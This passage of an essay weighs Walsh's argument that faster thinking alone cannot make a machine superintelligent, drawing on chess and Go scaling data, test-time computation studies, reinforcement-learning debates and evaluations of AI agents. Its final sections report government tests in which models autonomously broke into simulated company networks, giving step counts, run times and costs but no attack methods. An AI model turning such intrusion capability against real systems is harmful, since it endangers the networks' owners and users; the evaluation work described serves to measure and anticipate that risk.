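Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here too, because researchers have to wait for the results of experiments. If 80% of the work is thinking and a machine does that part 1,000 times faster, the job takes

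0.2 + 0.8/1,000 = 0.2008

of the time it used to take, so the whole runs only about 5 times faster.

Applied to Chalmers's example, this removes the four-year limit. Of the original two years per generation, thinking would take about 1.6 years and shrink with each generation, while experiments would continue to take 0.4 years. Twenty-five generations would then take a little over 13 years instead of four. Once the thinking took almost no time, a new generation would arrive about every five months, and at 10% each time, intelligence would rise by some 27% a year. That is exponential growth, which is all Walsh's definition of the singularity requires. Waiting for experiments would rule out infinite growth in a finite time, but not a slower intelligence explosion. To rule that out, Walsh needs the gains themselves to shrink. The dog argument doesn't show that they do, so he has to rely on his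 argument about diminishing returns.

The fifth of the time spent on experiments might not stay fixed, either. Many experiments in AI research run on computers and would get faster as the computers did, and a better researcher might need fewer of them. Other kinds of learning are harder to speed up. Sotala points to research on human experts, which found that weather forecasters become good at their jobs while intelligence analysts often don't. Forecasters find out quickly and clearly whether they were right, and analysts may never find out. Speeding up an analyst's mind would not bring the answer any sooner, and a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience a one-day wait as more than 2,700 years.

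### The program and the processor

The last reply concedes the most about speed. *Genius dogs*, the 1997 mailing-list post by Bostrom that led Sandberg to his remark about the uploaded dog, described how to get works of genius out of poodles. The method relies on the fact that a universal computer can run any program by repeating a few very simple operations, which even an animal might learn.

One reply is a thought experiment in which someone teaches twenty poodles the operations needed to run a program, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. Their brains are then copied onto a very powerful computer, where the copies run up and down a virtual tape that has the instructions written on it, so they don't need to remember any. The dogs will get bored and make mistakes, but not all at once, so the output is the answer most of them give, and any dog that disagrees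 gets a virtual electric shock. If the dogs are then given a program for general intelligence, or a simulation of a human genius's brain, they will together produce "amazing feats of genius", according to this reply.

If the dogs took a second over each step of a chess program that needed a billion steps per move, each move would take them almost 32 years. At a million times that speed, a move would take about 17 minutes, but the dogs would know no more about chess than before. Sandberg answered that the intelligence in this system is at a higher level than the dogs, just as ours is at a higher level than our neurons. He also joked about the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language.

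Sandberg is right, and his answer creates a problem for both sides. The poodles still can't play chess, so Bostrom has not refuted the claim that speed alone is insufficient. But a computer's processor understands chess no better than a poodle does, and computers play it better than any human because of the programs they run. Walsh's dog is stuck with the program evolution gave it, while engineers can give a computer a better program whenever they have one. Comparing a computer with the dog therefore requires comparing their programs, and we can learn little about those from the dog argument.

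One possible source of a better program is a general recipe for intelligence, which Bostrom guessed in 1997 might be simple enough for a person to memorise. It might consist of a few facts about the layout of a neural network and a simple rule for learning. Something like this has since worked remarkably well, but the network also needs vast amounts of training data, and what it learns is stored in billions of numbers that nobody could memorise.

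Everitt and his colleagues also answer the dog argument by citing Sotala, who argues that expertise consists largely of mental representations, patterns that an expert builds up through practice and uses to see at once what matters in a situation. Machine-learning systems form representations too, and could perhaps work with much larger ones. People can usually keep track of only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how events will unfold, while ordinary computer models already handle thousands of variables.

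This answers Walsh's suggestion that machines would lack people's experience and abstraction. But Sotala is closer to Walsh on hardware. In the 2016 draft of the paper, Sotala writes that giving an emulated brain more computer memory would not enlarge its working memory, which seems to depend on how well a brain separates relevant from irrelevant information.

A human-level mind might also be able to make better use of speed than a dog can. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 1998 that a goldfish can't understand us because it can't think abstractly at all, but that a mind capable of abstract thought should be able to understand a more capable one, at least in outline and perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no decisive argument against this and had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible, though he still felt that superhuman minds would be beyond us. If Hanson is right,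 a superintelligence would not be beyond a person's understanding in the way a person is beyond a dog's, and a faster processor would make up for the person's slowness. But understanding a better mind in outline is still far from matching it, just as a chess player can follow a commentary on a grandmaster's game without being able to play that well.

Four years before Walsh, Hutter (2012) stated his premise in almost the same terms in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, writing that humans are "not faster but more intelligent than dogs". He nevertheless finds it hard to clearly separate speed from intelligence. If a mind and its surroundings speed up together, nothing changes from the mind's point of view. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each thing it observes, so it should make better decisions, although it gets less new information per hour of its own thought. To an outside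 observer, a mind that makes better decisions in the same time looks more intelligent.

How much extra computation improves decisions depends on the program. Many AI programs use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and give an answer, and which give better answers the longer they run. A chess program that followed every line of play to the end would play perfectly, and only a lack of computing power prevents it. Hutter has described a theoretical agent, AIXI, that would make the best possible decision in any situation if it had infinite computing power, which no real machine can have. He adds that on more realistic problems, especially those that involve learning, most algorithms level off before they reach the best answer. Walsh's dog is an extreme case, because thinking faster does not enable it to play chess at all. Only experiments can show where a particular program levels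 off.

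## Does more computation make existing AI systems more capable?

Engineers can use fast hardware to give a finished AI system more computation while it works on a problem, or to train a different system beforehand. Walsh's dog illustrates the first use, since its brain runs faster but is otherwise unchanged. Walsh accepts that the second helps. Researchers have measured the effects of both, and many of the measurements come from chess, which is Walsh's example of something the faster dog still can't do.

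### Chess and Go

Alan Turing wrote the first chess program in the early 1950s, when no computer could run it. He had to work out the moves by hand, which took 15 to 30 minutes each, and the program looked only two moves ahead. As Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) recount in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, a computer from 2017 would need less than five milliseconds per move. The program would play exactly the same moves at least 180,000 times faster, which is about as close as chess comes to Walsh's fast-thinking dog.

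A program can instead use the saved time to look further ahead. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four turns ahead means examining 10⁴ = 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means examining 10⁶ = 1,000,000. A machine 100 times faster can therefore look one more move ahead for each side. Real positions usually offer more than ten moves, but good programs ignore most of them.

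Thompson and colleagues estimated how much stronger chess programs become with more computing power, using records from 1957 to 2019, a period in which the programs' computing power grew 100 million-fold. A tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 points in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. That is about 73 points per doubling, and a player rated 73 points above an opponent can expect to score about 60% against them. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had planned on a similar gain of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

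Each further 242 Elo points requires ten times as much computation as the last, so Thompson and colleagues conclude that exponential growth in computing power produces only linear improvement. That conclusion depends partly on the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means that the stronger player expects to score ten times as much as the opponent. A tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the ratio of their expected scores by about four. The returns still diminish, but much less steeply than "linear" suggests.

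These figures compare different programs, and programmers were improving their methods while the hardware improved. Some of the gain shown by the trend line may therefore come from better programs rather than more computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that separates the two effects. A modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware. Old programs also play much better on modern machines.

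A single straight line also can't show whether one program gains less from each successive doubling. The gains must eventually shrink, because chess is finite and a perfect player can't improve. The strongest programs already draw most of their games against each other, so they have fewer points left to gain from extra thinking time.

In Go, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a similar gain of 246 points, but computing power explained only 49% of the variation in performance, compared with 88% in chess. One of the big advances came in 2006 from a new method, Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by sampling many ways the game might continue.

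Weather forecasting offers a cleaner test of speed because forecasters have a deadline. The American weather agency can test whether a computer twice as fast would help by taking a forecast that is due in one hour and letting it run for two. Such tests show that the longer run can improve the forecast. Over the years, the error in the agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in its computing power.

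More computation clearly makes a program more capable if it already has the rules of the game and a way of searching, but Walsh's dog has neither.

### Can speed replace years of experience?

Walsh doubted that a higher clock speed could bypass the years of experience and training that people need. A year after his paper, Google's DeepMind did something very similar in chess. Its program AlphaZero started with only the rules and played more than 40 million games against itself in about nine hours. After about four hours, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time. A person playing ten games a day would need over 10,000 years to play as many.

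Walsh could rightly reply that clock speed didn't do this by itself. DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips working in parallel, and AlphaZero had a method for learning from its games, without which it would not have improved. But given a learning method, fast hardware let AlphaZero play an enormous number of games in a working day. That speed made up for its slow learning, since it needed far more games than any grandmaster has ever played.

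The computation used in training also reduced how much AlphaZero had to search during a game. It beat Stockfish while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Thompson and colleagues note that AlphaZero uses more computation to evaluate positions than to look far ahead.

Chess suits this approach unusually well because a computer can simulate the game completely from its rules and generate experience as fast as it can calculate. Nobody can simulate a year of medical practice or a negotiation so faithfully. Language models partly avoid this problem by learning language and a good deal of common knowledge from what people have already written.

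### Trying again and thinking longer

The simplest way to give a trained language model more computation is to let it try a problem many times. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p*, that the tries are independent, and that a reliable checker can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p*, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 2%, then at least one of a hundred tries will succeed about 87% of the time. If *p* is zero, more tries won't help, just as thinking faster wouldn't help Walsh's dog. Most real cases lie in between. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it has some tiny chance of producing almost any text, including a proof it has no systematic way to find. But if *p* is one in a million, a hundred tries will produce a success only about 0.01% of the time, and an even chance of success takes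 nearly 700,000 tries.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues tested how models perform when given many attempts at the same problem. An open model fixed about one in six of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each, and more than half with 250. Pythia, an older family of models, was much like Walsh's dog, solving none of a set of competition programming problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

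The benefit of more tries depends on how reliably the correct answer can be identified. Software comes with tests that a computer can run, but many questions have no such test, and the correct answer may be lost among the wrong ones. One remedy is to take the most common answer, but if a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, more tries make the vote more likely to be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that in mathematics, voting and other ways of choosing without a reliable checker stopped improving after a few hundred tries.

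A model can also use extra computation to reason step by step, writing down intermediate results and building on them instead of starting over with each try. Someone multiplying two four-digit numbers does much better by writing out the partial products than by guessing the answer a hundred times. The same is true of a language model, because it does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces and can use what it has written as working memory.

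Step-by-step work also lets a model catch mistakes early. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 90% of the time, one attempt at the whole problem succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and two independent attempts raise that to about 58%. If the model can instead check each step and redo it once when it is wrong, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole problem about 90% of the time. This takes about eleven steps on average, compared with twenty for two full attempts. Real models are less reliable at checking themselves, but the example shows that the benefit of more computation depends heavily on how a system uses it.

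In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared giving a model more computation when it answers questions with using a larger model. They sorted competition mathematics problems by how often a small model solved them. On problems the small model already had a reasonable chance of solving, this extra test-time computation could make it outperform a model about fourteen times larger, with total computation held equal. This worked when the model had relatively few questions to answer, because each one requires the extra computation. On the hardest problems, extra test-time computation helped very little, and training a larger model was a better use of the computation.

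### Where the gains level off

The models are much stronger now, but each additional unit of computation still tends to help less than the one before. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the success rate on its hacking tasks rose by about the same amount each time it doubled the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) a model could read and write. If each doubling added five percentage points, going from 50% to 90% would take eight doublings, or 256 times as many tokens.

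The extra computation can still be worthwhile. On two collections of software tasks, the AI Security Institute found that raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved performance by about 25%. On the institute's own hacking tasks, the latest models kept improving with limits of 100 million tokens or more. Testers who stop a model early can therefore underestimate its ability.

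How much extra computation helps depends heavily on the kind of task. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, it helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and hardly at all where feedback is late or missing. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

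Longer tasks also require disproportionately more computation. An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on a one-hour task, and billions on a one-week task. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the human's time by 60 but the agent's tokens by roughly a thousand. A faster machine can make this tolerable, but speed alone is an inefficient way to handle very long tasks.

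More training changes how much a model gains from extra thinking. MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance eventually levelled off in every period of model releases it examined, and that models trained with more computation scored higher at any given amount of test-time computation. A developer could cut training computation to a tenth and make up the loss with about 25 times as much computation at test time. This trade-off depends on the task, because larger models gained more from each token on long, difficult tasks, while smaller ones gained more on easy tasks.

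Changing the software around a model can sometimes make it more capable without extra speed or training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules, and OpenAI was surprised by how badly its model GPT-5.6 Sol did on it. In the official test set-up, no leading model got past the first level of one of the games. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of that game once the software kept its earlier reasoning and condensed it when it grew too long. Running the original set-up faster would not have helped, because the model would still have lost its earlier reasoning. This supports Walsh's view that intelligence depends on more than speed, but engineers fixed the problem by changing two settings.

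### What does training add?

Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of computation, and researchers disagree about what it achieves. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one try at each problem, but with many tries the original models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made models more likely to find solutions that the original models could already produce.

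In terms of the formula, training had raised *p* on many problems without raising it above zero on new ones. That would still be very useful. Raising *p* from 2% to 50% gives a model the same chance of success in one try as it previously had in about 34, without needing a checker to pick out the try that worked.

Two replies appeared within months. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model given hundreds of tries can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers reached by sound reasoning, the trained models still outperformed the original ones. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model got wrong on every attempt.

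The replies make it hard to maintain that reinforcement learning can never add an ability, though Yue and colleagues may well have been right about the shorter training runs they studied. The dispute matters less for Walsh's argument than it seems, because both sides describe a change to the program rather than extra speed.

### A better model or more time?

A new model may succeed where an older one failed because it had more time to work, so a fair comparison gives both the same token limit. The AI Security Institute has done this for hacking. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The limit was 2.5 million tokens throughout, so the improvement didn't come from letting models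 write more. However, larger models use more computation per token, and developers had spent much more on training.

The institute also gave models a simulated company network to break into, an attack of 32 steps that it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never completed it in ten attempts with the same limit of 100 million tokens. This difference is weak evidence, because if the two models had been equally good, all three successes would have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The average number of steps completed is better evidence, at 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. Both models were still improving as their token limits increased,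 so Opus 4.6 might have gone further with more tokens.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a much harder network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This suggests that better models mattered more than more thinking, but it doesn't show that Sol lacked the ability altogether. As Thesis9 notes in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The test also had no defenders watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended.

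The two Astra models are more useful to compare because both succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older model got into the same network in nearly three times as long, so extra time could make up for the difference between the two models on this task. GPT-5.6 Sol may have needed only a longer run, or more time may not have helped, just as Walsh argues that thinking faster would not help a dog play chess. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require another test with a much larger budget for Sol.
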